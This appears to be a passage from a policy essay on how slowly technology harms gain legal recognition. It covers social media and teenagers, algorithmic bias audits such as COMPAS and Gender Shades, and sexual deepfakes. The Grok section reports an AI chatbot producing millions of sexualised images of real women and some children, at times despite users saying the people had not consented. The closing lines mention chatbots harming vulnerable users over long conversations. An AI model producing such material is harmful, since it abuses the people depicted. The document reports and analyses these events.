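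Individuals and school districts can still sue. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, when Meta settled on 30 October (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*) and Snap did so three days later (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Each settlement compensates someone but also keeps evidence out of open court. Holly Grosshans of the campaign group Common Sense Media, interviewed in Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026), welcomed many of the August terms but would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear what Meta knew and when.

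### Australia's age limit

Australia acted through parliament instead of the courts. In November 2024 it passed a law that requires large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$50 million. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube among the platforms covered.

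The first results are modest. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and its *Early days early insights* (2026) covers the first three months. eSafety found that the share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. But more than eight in ten were still using social media, most of them as often as before, and their parents knew less about it, according to FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026).

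Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes an independent study of 408 adolescents with closely matching results. More than 85% of those under 16 were still on restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% said they used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% used someone else's. Only about two-thirds had encountered any age check, and among the most common checks was simply asking users their age.

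The figures measure enforcement in its first months. They don't show whether keeping children off social media improves their mental health, because most of them stayed on it. If platforms tighten their checks, Australia could provide evidence on the effects of whole groups of friends losing their accounts together, which studies of individual deactivation cannot. Bilston, Brown and colleagues have set up a four-stage study to look for such effects (*Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, 2026). Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are preparing similar laws without waiting for its results.

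### Rules ahead of the science

American courts were able to act before scientists agreed because they asked narrower questions. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether negligent design was more likely than not a substantial cause of one woman's illness, which can be true even if the average effect on teenagers is close to zero. The states accused Meta of misleading the public and of collecting data on children under 13, and neither claim requires proof that Instagram causes depression. A settlement requires no finding, only a decision by Meta that paying was better than risking a verdict in a trial where Zuckerberg would testify.

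There is a reasonable case for acting before harm is proven. Waiting for proof kept leaded petrol on sale for decades, and Meta held data that outside scientists lacked. Silencing notifications at night by default also has little downside for teenagers, even if it turns out to do no good.

The objection to bargaining is that it produces rules both sides will accept, and nobody has to show that the rules work. The settlement requires hiding likes, although this did not improve well-being in Instagram's own test. Endless scrolling, one of the features that worried the plaintiffs most, remains. Some terms also go further than the law could easily have gone. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that plaintiffs could not sue over the lack of time limits and night blocks, but both are now central to the agreement she approved.

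In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, Kosseff (2026) argues that the states used the threat of ruin to obtain limits on speech that the Constitution forbids them to impose. An appeals court had blocked a California law on like counts on constitutional grounds in 2025. Meta can give up its own rights, but the teenagers whose access it restricts and the adults who must now prove their age had no part in the negotiations.

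The agreement could still help settle the science. It sets up an independent research foundation, and Meta will give it data from users who consent. Meta is also about to change the same features for millions of teenagers at once. If researchers could compare the teenagers' well-being before and after, they would learn more than they could from the Haugen surveys. Whether they can make that comparison will depend on how much of the data the foundation is free to publish.

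The five dates for social media and teenagers' mental health, with the United States as the country, are:

1. Product in use: 2006, when Facebook opened to everyone aged 13 or over.
2. First credible warning: 2011, with the American Academy of Pediatrics' guidance. Its evidence was thin, and a stricter reader might start with Twenge's article of 2017.
3. Public issue: 2021, after Haugen's disclosures.
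4. Official finding: none from a health agency. In 2023 the Surgeon General warned of a serious risk and said that nobody could yet call social media safe enough for children, but he did not conclude that it causes mental illness.
5. Binding rule: 2026, with the court-approved settlement. California passed a law against addictive feeds in 2024, but it covers one state and companies have fought it in court. The recognition lag is 15 years, or 9 from Twenge's article.

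## Biased algorithms: harm that only audits could show

Someone who is refused bail, a job or a benefit on the advice of software usually can't tell whether it treated them unfairly, because they don't know how it treated anyone else. A teenager, by contrast, can at least say whether Instagram makes her feel worse. The harm from biased software is a difference between groups, and it appears only when somebody collects many decisions and compares them, much as Doll and Hill compared smokers with non-smokers. Researchers call this an external audit when outsiders do it.

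Occasionally a victim can make the comparison alone, although few people can do so for a bail decision. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a tutoring company that settled with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2023, after the agency accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. One applicant had applied twice, changing only her date of birth, and got an interview only when she gave the later date.

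### The dispute over COMPAS

American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), derives the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company does not disclose the calculation, so defendants cannot check it.

Researchers had an early reason to check such scores. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army studied 532 men on a work-release programme whom staff had rated with a different commercial score. The score had wrongly classed 42.7% of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men. Whiteacre urged prisons and similar institutions to run the same simple check themselves. Yet when Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk scores in 2013, Desmarais found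 no substantial body of research on racial bias in them.

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, did the check on COMPAS in 2016. Florida's open-records laws gave it the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. The reporters matched these to criminal records and looked for new arrests within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 defendants, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending:

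| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Had a medium or high score, and did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

The top row shows the false-positive rate, which is the share of defendants who did not reoffend whom the software had marked as risky. It was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe relied on the bottom row, which shows that defendants with a medium or high score were roughly equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally" rejected the charge of bias. Other researchers confirmed that the scores were about equally well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same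 score reoffended at about the same rate.

ProPublica answered that the scores might serve judges well and still look very different to defendants. A judge wants to know what a score predicts, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad score anyway.

### Why both standards cannot hold

A small example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose software rates 100 people in group A and 100 in group B as having a high or low risk of reoffending. In both groups, 60% of the people rated high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those rated low risk.

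- In group A it rates 50 people high, of whom 30 reoffend and 20 do not. Of the 50 rated low, 10 reoffend.
- In group B it rates 25 people high, of whom 15 reoffend and 10 do not. Of the 75 rated low, 15 reoffend.

People with the same rating are equally likely to reoffend in either group. But in group A, the software rates 20 of the 60 people who never reoffend as high risk, a false-positive rate of 33%. In group B, it does so for 10 of 70, or 14%. The base rate, the share of people who reoffend, is 40% in A and 30% in B.

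Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no redesign can remove this conflict. She derived an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of people rated high who do reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the software missed. For group A, the false-positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 33%. If two groups have the same v but different p, they cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same m. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

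In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that give a probability. Unless prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates, the scores cannot both be calibrated within each group and have the same average across groups for people with the same outcome. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software.

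Northpointe had a commercial interest in its defence, as the tobacco companies had in theirs, but its arithmetic was sound. But that arithmetic can't determine which standard a court should use. Chouldechova pointed out that when a high score leads to a harsher penalty, unequal false-positive rates mean that harmless people in one group receive that penalty more often than harmless people in the other. A court may reasonably decide that this matters more than calibration.

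The base rates are also open to question, because the data measure arrests rather than crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to a biased measure. Patterson found a similar problem with lead, where the standard of comparison was itself contaminated. ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but hardly changed the false-positive rates on which ProPublica based its accusation.

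### Gender Shades

An audit of face-analysis software two years later met much less resistance, since nobody could defend the errors as necessary for another kind of fairness. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. They first found that about 80% and 86% of the people in two existing collections of test photographs had lighter skin. A product could therefore do badly on dark-skinned women and still get an excellent overall score.

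So they built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified the faces by skin type on a six-point medical scale. Overall, the products were right 88% to 94% of the time. Their error rates were between 0% and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

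Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone to test whether poor photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap. The South African portraits were of good quality and included people of many skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

The companies received the results in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press did, and all three released new versions within seven months. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the gap between Microsoft's error rates for its best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5. IBM still misclassified 17% of darker-skinned women. It had reported 3.5% from its own version of the test, but had counted only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned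 women. The contrast with Amazon suggests that naming companies put pressure on them, although nobody knows how Amazon's product would have scored in 2017.

Buolamwini and Gebru could test the systems without a leak or lawsuit because the companies sold access to anyone who wanted to send in pictures. Their test was cheap to repeat and gave companies an error rate to reduce, much as blood tests gave a measure of lead exposure to reduce. However, it covered only one task. In 2019 the US government's standards institute tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. In 2020, after protests over racism in policing, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police. Better accuracy would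 not have satisfied critics who objected to police surveillance itself.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents who lost childcare benefits knew they were being harmed long before anyone could show that an algorithm had contributed. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the tax authorities introduced in 2013 to flag benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. Not being a Dutch citizen raised an applicant's risk score. A high score stopped the payments and sent the file to an official, who could not see the reasons for the score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

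The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received because of a missing signature. If a parent they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Tens of thousands of families were affected. The journalist Heikkilä interviewed a mother, Leysner, who lost nine years to the ordeal and sometimes had to send her son to school with a hole in his shoe.

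Outsiders could not audit the model, because the authorities kept its workings secret. Parents, lawyers, whistle-blowers and the National Ombudsman raised the alarm about the treatment of families, which became a public scandal in 2018. In May 2019 the news organisations RTL Nieuws and Trouw reported that the tax office had used records of dual nationality when choosing whom to investigate, and members of parliament demanded answers (Dutch News' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations*, 2019). The privacy regulator ruled in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory (NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). A parliamentary inquiry that December called the injustice unprecedented, and the government resigned in January 2021.

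Amnesty International calls the algorithm a small part of the scandal. Harsh rules and a demand that fraud detection recover enough money to cover its own costs did much of the damage. The case is therefore better evidence of how such a harm comes to light than of how much harm algorithms do. Debt made the families' suffering visible, and investigators found the discrimination while looking into it. If an algorithm had rejected the same families when they first applied, the discrimination might have gone unnoticed. The resignation did not end the practice. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported that the regulator said in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed".

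### Rules in force, postponed and repealed

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in November 2021 and enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor calculate an impact ratio for each race and sex, and must publish the results. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not cover age or disability.

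Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the first six months. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (2024) looked at 391 employers and found audits from 18. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use the software. Some employers stopped using the software to avoid the trouble, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.

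In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The law still requires audits.

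The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes much further, though its main duties have been delayed. It classes software for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement as high-risk, and requires the makers of such software to examine their data for bias, manage risks and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin in August 2028. The same amendment widens the legal grounds for using personal data to look for bias (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This makes bias easier to detect, because auditors cannot compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them.

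In May 2024 Colorado passed an act requiring companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about people, but it repealed that requirement before it took effect. Legislators first postponed the act from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it in court, a judge suspended enforcement in April, and the US Justice Department joined xAI's side, according to Enterprise DNA. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that keeps duties to inform consumers but drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but LawFuel notes that the suspension also covers it until the court rules on a further request from xAI.

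### Did people lose interest?

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle", using the environment as his main example. At first, only specialists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who believe society can solve the problem quickly. Next they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Their interest declines and another issue replaces the first, which still regains attention occasionally. Downs thought this happens mostly to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit others, and are not exciting to watch.

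Algorithmic bias fits that description well, and the order of events fits too: scandals between 2016 and 2021, ambitious laws by 2024, then doubts about the cost. New York's law, which remains in effect but is barely enforced, looks like an example of Downs's last stage. But his theory is about the public, and the complaints about cost came mainly from companies. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between supporters of regulation and those worried about burdens on business, during which technology firms warned that companies would avoid the state. Lobbying and xAI's lawsuit are enough to explain Colorado's retreat, even if public feeling did not change.

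In Europe, competition with other countries probably mattered more. The European Commission proposed the delay as part of a "Competitiveness Package", according to Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a second, practical reason for the delay: companies were supposed to have technical standards to follow before the duties began.

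Newer fears had some influence on what legislators did. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). European politicians were evidently still willing to regulate AI, but they moved faster on a harm that anyone could recognise immediately.

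Downs's cycle is therefore a weak explanation of why the rules changed when they did. It better explains why weakening them was politically easy, since most of the people who lose by it do not know that they do. Testing even this would require measuring public attention to algorithmic bias, to see whether it fell before the laws were weakened or only afterwards.

The five dates for biased algorithms, with the United States as the country for the last three, are:

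1. Product in use: 2001, when New York State began trying out COMPAS on people on probation. Parole boards had used paper scoring systems for decades.
2. First credible warning: 2006, with Whiteacre's study. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality had found that a London medical school's admissions program discriminated against women and ethnic minorities, but the school had written that program for itself.
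3. Public issue: 2016, after ProPublica's investigation.
4. Official finding: 2019, from the federal tests of face recognition. No comparable federal finding covers risk scores in the courts.
5. Binding rule: 2021, New York City's hiring law, which is only local. The recognition lag is 15 years, or 17 to the start of enforcement. Congress has passed no law of its own on algorithmic bias, so for a national rule the count has reached 20 years and is still running.

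## Sexual deepfakes: a visible harm and a slow law

A sexual deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person naked or in a sexual act. A woman who finds one of herself online can tell without an audit that someone has harmed her, and she can describe what it did to her. Journalists reported on these videos within weeks of their first appearance, but the United States had no federal law against sharing them until 2025, partly because politicians saw deepfakes as a different kind of problem.

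### The first videos

Late in 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. The journalist Samantha Cole tracked him down and published the first in-depth article that December, as she recalls in VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. By mid-January other users had built an app for people without technical skills. KQED named Gal Gadot, Daisy Ridley and Taylor Swift among the early victims. Users were soon also sharing fakes of private citizens, including girls they had known at high school, according to VICE. Reddit closed the deepfakes group in February 2018, when it had almost 100,000 members, according to *Reddit bans 'deepfakes' face-swap porn community* (Hern, 2018).

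Years before deepfakes existed, Noelle Martin, an Australian law student, discovered that strangers were pasting her face into pornographic photographs. She campaigned for a law, and in 2017 New South Wales made it a crime to share intimate images, including altered ones, without consent. The law therefore covered sexual deepfakes some months before the first one appeared on Reddit.

### Deception or abuse

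In most other places, the public argument was about truth. TechHQ's *Deepfake videos double in less than a year* recounts that, after the disputes over fake news in 2016, many people expected deepfakes to become a weapon of "information warfare". In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost double the December 2018 count of 7,964. Of these, 14,056, or 96%, were non-consensual pornography, according to iStart's *Double trouble as deepfakes surge*. IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that all the pornographic videos showed women, while women were the subjects of 39% of the non-pornographic deepfakes that Deeptrace analysed on YouTube.

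The 96% figure depends on where Deeptrace looked. The company searched pornographic sites as well as general video sites, which would have raised the share of pornography it found, and it relied on English-language sources. But even if it had missed nine out of every ten deepfakes of other kinds, there would have been about 6,200 of them instead of 622, and pornography would still have made up 69% of the total. Deeptrace probably undercounted pornographic videos, because people also share them in private messages, as GBV Learning Network's *What You Need To Know About Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* points out.

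The remedy for deepfakes depends on which harm people have in mind. If the danger is that deepfakes deceive, the victim is the viewer, and the remedy is to detect or label them. Facebook put more than $10 million into a contest for detection software in 2019, and the first federal law to mention deepfakes, passed that December, called for a report from the intelligence agencies on their use by foreign governments. None of this helped women in pornographic deepfakes. Many of the videos were already labelled as fakes, and viewers knew they were fake. VICE argued in 2019 that political uses might come later, but that people were then using deepfakes for their original purpose, to harass women.

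Sexual deepfakes and the threat deepfakes pose to democracy were never entirely separate problems. In April 2018 someone circulated a pornographic deepfake of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist who had criticised the government. She later wrote that it had made her censor herself. The deepfake was an attack on public debate as well as on her, but few politicians who worried about deepfakes and democracy had that sort of attack in mind.

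### Laws that almost fitted

Victims could seldom use existing laws. A defamation claim is weak if the person who posted the video called it a fake. Copyright in the original footage usually belongs to whoever filmed it. Section 230 protected host sites from lawsuits, and the people who made the videos were often anonymous or abroad.

The existing laws that best fit sexual deepfakes were those on intimate-image abuse, which forbid sharing private sexual pictures of someone without consent. More than 40 American states had such a law by 2019, but most had written it for real photographs. A defendant could argue that the body in a deepfake video was not the victim's, so the video had exposed nothing private about her.

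Virginia solved this in 2019 by extending its existing offence to "falsely created" images. California passed two laws that October (Tech Brew, 2019). One allowed people to sue anyone who made a pornographic deepfake of them without consent, and the other banned deepfakes of political candidates in the 60 days before an election. Virginia's amendment took effect about 18 months after Cole's article, before any national scandal. This suggests that legislators can act quickly when they only have to add a few words to an offence they already accept.

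England and Wales had the same kind of offence from 2015, but Parliament had expressly excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them, so the result was the opposite. An existing legal category helps new victims only if someone is willing to apply it to them, and the 2015 law treated a faked picture as a lesser wrong than a real one.

### Schoolgirls, a singer and the campaigners

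Three developments made it harder to treat sexual deepfakes as a curiosity about celebrities. The first was cheap software. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* dates the first app for making fake nudes of women to around 2019. A year later Deeptrace, by then called Sensity, found a service on the messaging app Telegram that had produced such images of more than 100,000 women, most of them apparently private individuals.

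Then the software reached schools. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had been sharing fake nude pictures of them. The next month the same thing happened to Francesca Mani, a 14-year-old in New Jersey, and to Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. Berry's family spent nearly nine months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, and succeeded only after the office of their senator, Ted Cruz, contacted the company. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 15% of American high school students said they knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

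In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter). One post received more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X removed it. X then temporarily blocked searches for her name, and the White House called on Congress to act. Within a week, senators had introduced the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims sue. The Senate passed it that July and again in January 2026.

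Swift had been among the first victims of sexual deepfakes six years before the 2024 images, but no senator introduced a bill on her behalf then. The 2024 images reached a far larger audience, so the two episodes are not fully comparable. But the victim and the kind of abuse were the same, so the severity of the wrong cannot explain the difference in response.

Mani and Berry went to Washington with their parents to lobby for a law. A politician who might have avoided discussing pornography could easily stand beside a 14-year-old and her mother. Campaigners had also worked to change the vocabulary. The usual phrase, "revenge porn", implies that the victim provoked somebody and that the result is entertainment. They replaced it with "image-based sexual abuse", which identifies the act as an offence and covers both real and fake pictures. This was a deliberate use of symbolic connotation, a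 concept from the social amplification framework.

### South Korea and the Take It Down Act

In 2020 South Korea made it a crime to produce sexual deepfakes for distribution. In August 2024 journalists exposed a network of Telegram groups, many of them grouped by school or university, in which members shared fakes of classmates, teachers and relatives. Women protested in Seoul, and about a month after the exposure, on 26 September, the National Assembly changed the law. Buying, keeping or watching a sexual deepfake now carries up to three years in prison. The maximum sentence for making one rose from five years to seven, and prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker meant to distribute it. One difficulty is that many of the suspects were teenagers, so the harsher sentences fall largely on schoolchildren.

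In the United States, the Republican senator Ted Cruz sponsored the Take It Down Act with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The first part makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the victim is an adult, the prosecution must show that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime, but making one and keeping it is not.

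The second part requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty, which began on 19 May 2026, a year after the signing.

Few people objected to the criminal offences, but digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation attacked the removal duty. The Act sets no specific penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no guaranteed way to contest one. Platforms risk a penalty from the FTC if they leave up an abusive picture, but have legal protection if they remove a lawful one in good faith. A cautious company will therefore remove anything someone complains about, which could include journalism, lawful pornography or satire. Trump gave critics a specific reason to worry when he told Congress in March 2025 that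 he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make image abuse a crime, opposed this part of the bill. It feared that the duty would invite false complaints and give victims false hope. The law has been in operation for only a few months, which is too short a time to test these predictions about how people will use it. The Swift case already shows a simpler limitation, which is that an image can spread widely before the 48-hour deadline. One post in that case reached 45 million views in well under that time.

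Before 2025 no federal criminal law specifically covered the sharing of real intimate images of adults, although victims had been asking for one for about a decade. Some of Congress's delay over deepfakes was therefore part of a longer delay over intimate-image abuse in general. Virginia already had an offence covering real images, which made it easy to deal with deepfakes. In Congress, alarm about deepfakes helped to pass a law that covered real images too.

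Britain extended its law in stages. The Online Safety Act of 2023 made it an offence, from January 2024, to share an intimate image that "appears to show" someone, which closed the gap Parliament had left in 2015. In June 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create such an image of an adult, or to ask someone else to create one, but ministers did not bring that offence into force immediately.

### Grok

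Until the end of 2025, most sexual deepfakes came from specialised apps and sites. Then a mainstream company's chatbot, Grok, started to publish them. Grok was made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X. Users could ask Grok's public account on X to alter photographs, and everybody could see the results. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs.

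Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period to be sexualised, and from this estimated a total of about three million.

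The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition adds more uncertainty than the sampling, because the group counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. A third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that 53% of the images it collected showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of whom appeared to be women. The three groups used somewhat different methods, but all found sexualised or scantily clothed people in a large share of what Grok was posting.

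X at first blamed its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that X's safety account warned of consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Two days later X limited image requests on Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it stopped the account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

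Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. British ministers brought the dormant offence of creating such images into force in February. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an EU investigation into whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform. In the United States, the removal duty had not yet taken effect, and the tool kept running "with limited government intervention" (Bloomberg Law, *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight*, 2026).

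### A ban on the tools

Earlier laws punished people who made or shared the images, or required platforms to remove them. The EU went further and banned the software that makes them, in the same amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties on biased software. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. In March 2026 Parliament adopted a position that did, and negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 7 May. The ban took effect on 2 December, eleven months after the flood of images on X.

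The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes non-consensual intimate material as "sexual violence and abuse against individuals, in particular women". It bans AI systems whose purpose is to make such material, and general-purpose systems if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company can no longer defend itself, as X tried to, by saying that only its users intended the abuse. It has to consider likely misuse before release, much as Touart wanted the makers of leaded petrol to do in 1925. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies face the lower of the two.

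To protect free expression, the ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people that show intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. It excludes images made with the person's explicit consent, cartoons, and pictures in which the intimate parts are covered. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry in January showed women in bikinis, and neither the EU ban nor the American Act appears to cover ordinary pictures of that kind showing adults. Laws on harassment or personal data may still apply.

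Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular sites for such images were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge a law, but many of these sites have operators who are hard to identify, a problem victims also faced in 2018. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed a new rule, since an existing one already required X to assess and reduce such risks.

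In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images. In October it moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article, citing Reuters, says Grok had kept producing sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

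### Whose injury counted

Recognition came slowly even though the harm was visible, because the people who first saw it had little power to define it. In 2018 the known victims were mostly actresses and singers, whom many people considered acceptable subjects of sexual fantasy, and private women, whom reporters could not easily name without humiliating them further. A victim who spoke publicly also risked sending more people to look for the video. By contrast, legislators could easily imagine themselves as the hypothetical victims of political deepfakes, who were candidates and voters.

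A rival explanation is that legislators were responding to a growing number of victims, since sexual deepfakes were much rarer in 2018 than in 2024. This probably explains much of the later urgency, but not why political deepfakes received the money and attention they did in 2019, when Deeptrace had found more than 20 pornographic deepfake videos for every one of any other kind.

Once legislators saw the images as a form of sexual abuse, they no longer had to settle how deepfakes would affect truth or democracy. They could ask, as they already did about real photographs, whether the person was identifiable, whether she had consented and who had published the image. South Korea, which already treated sexual deepfakes as a crime, took only weeks to toughen its law. Treating the images as sexual abuse helped less with the companies that supplied the tools, because intimate-image laws had always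 focused on the person who shared the picture. Legislators did not address the companies' role until the Grok case.

The five dates for sexual deepfakes, with the United States as the country for the last three, are:

1. Product in use: 2018, when an app made the technology available to people without technical skills.
2. First credible warning: 2017, with Cole's article that December.
3. Public issue: 2024, after the images of Swift. News coverage in 2018 was heavy but soon turned to political deception.
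4. Official finding: 2023, when the FBI warned that criminals were turning ordinary photographs into explicit images, and that the victims included children.
5. Binding rule: 2025, the Take It Down Act. Virginia's law of 2019 applied only to people who shared images and put no duty on companies. The recognition lag is 8 years, or 2 for anyone who counts Virginia.

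## Chatbots, delusions and suicide

A chatbot's influence on a disturbed user is harder to show to a police officer than a sexual deepfake, because it builds up over weeks of private conversation in which each reply may look friendly and harmless. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) locates this kind of harm in the pattern of exchanges rather than in any single output. Families often read the conversations only after a breakdown or a death, and until 2025 they had no shared term for what they found.

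### Warnings without cases

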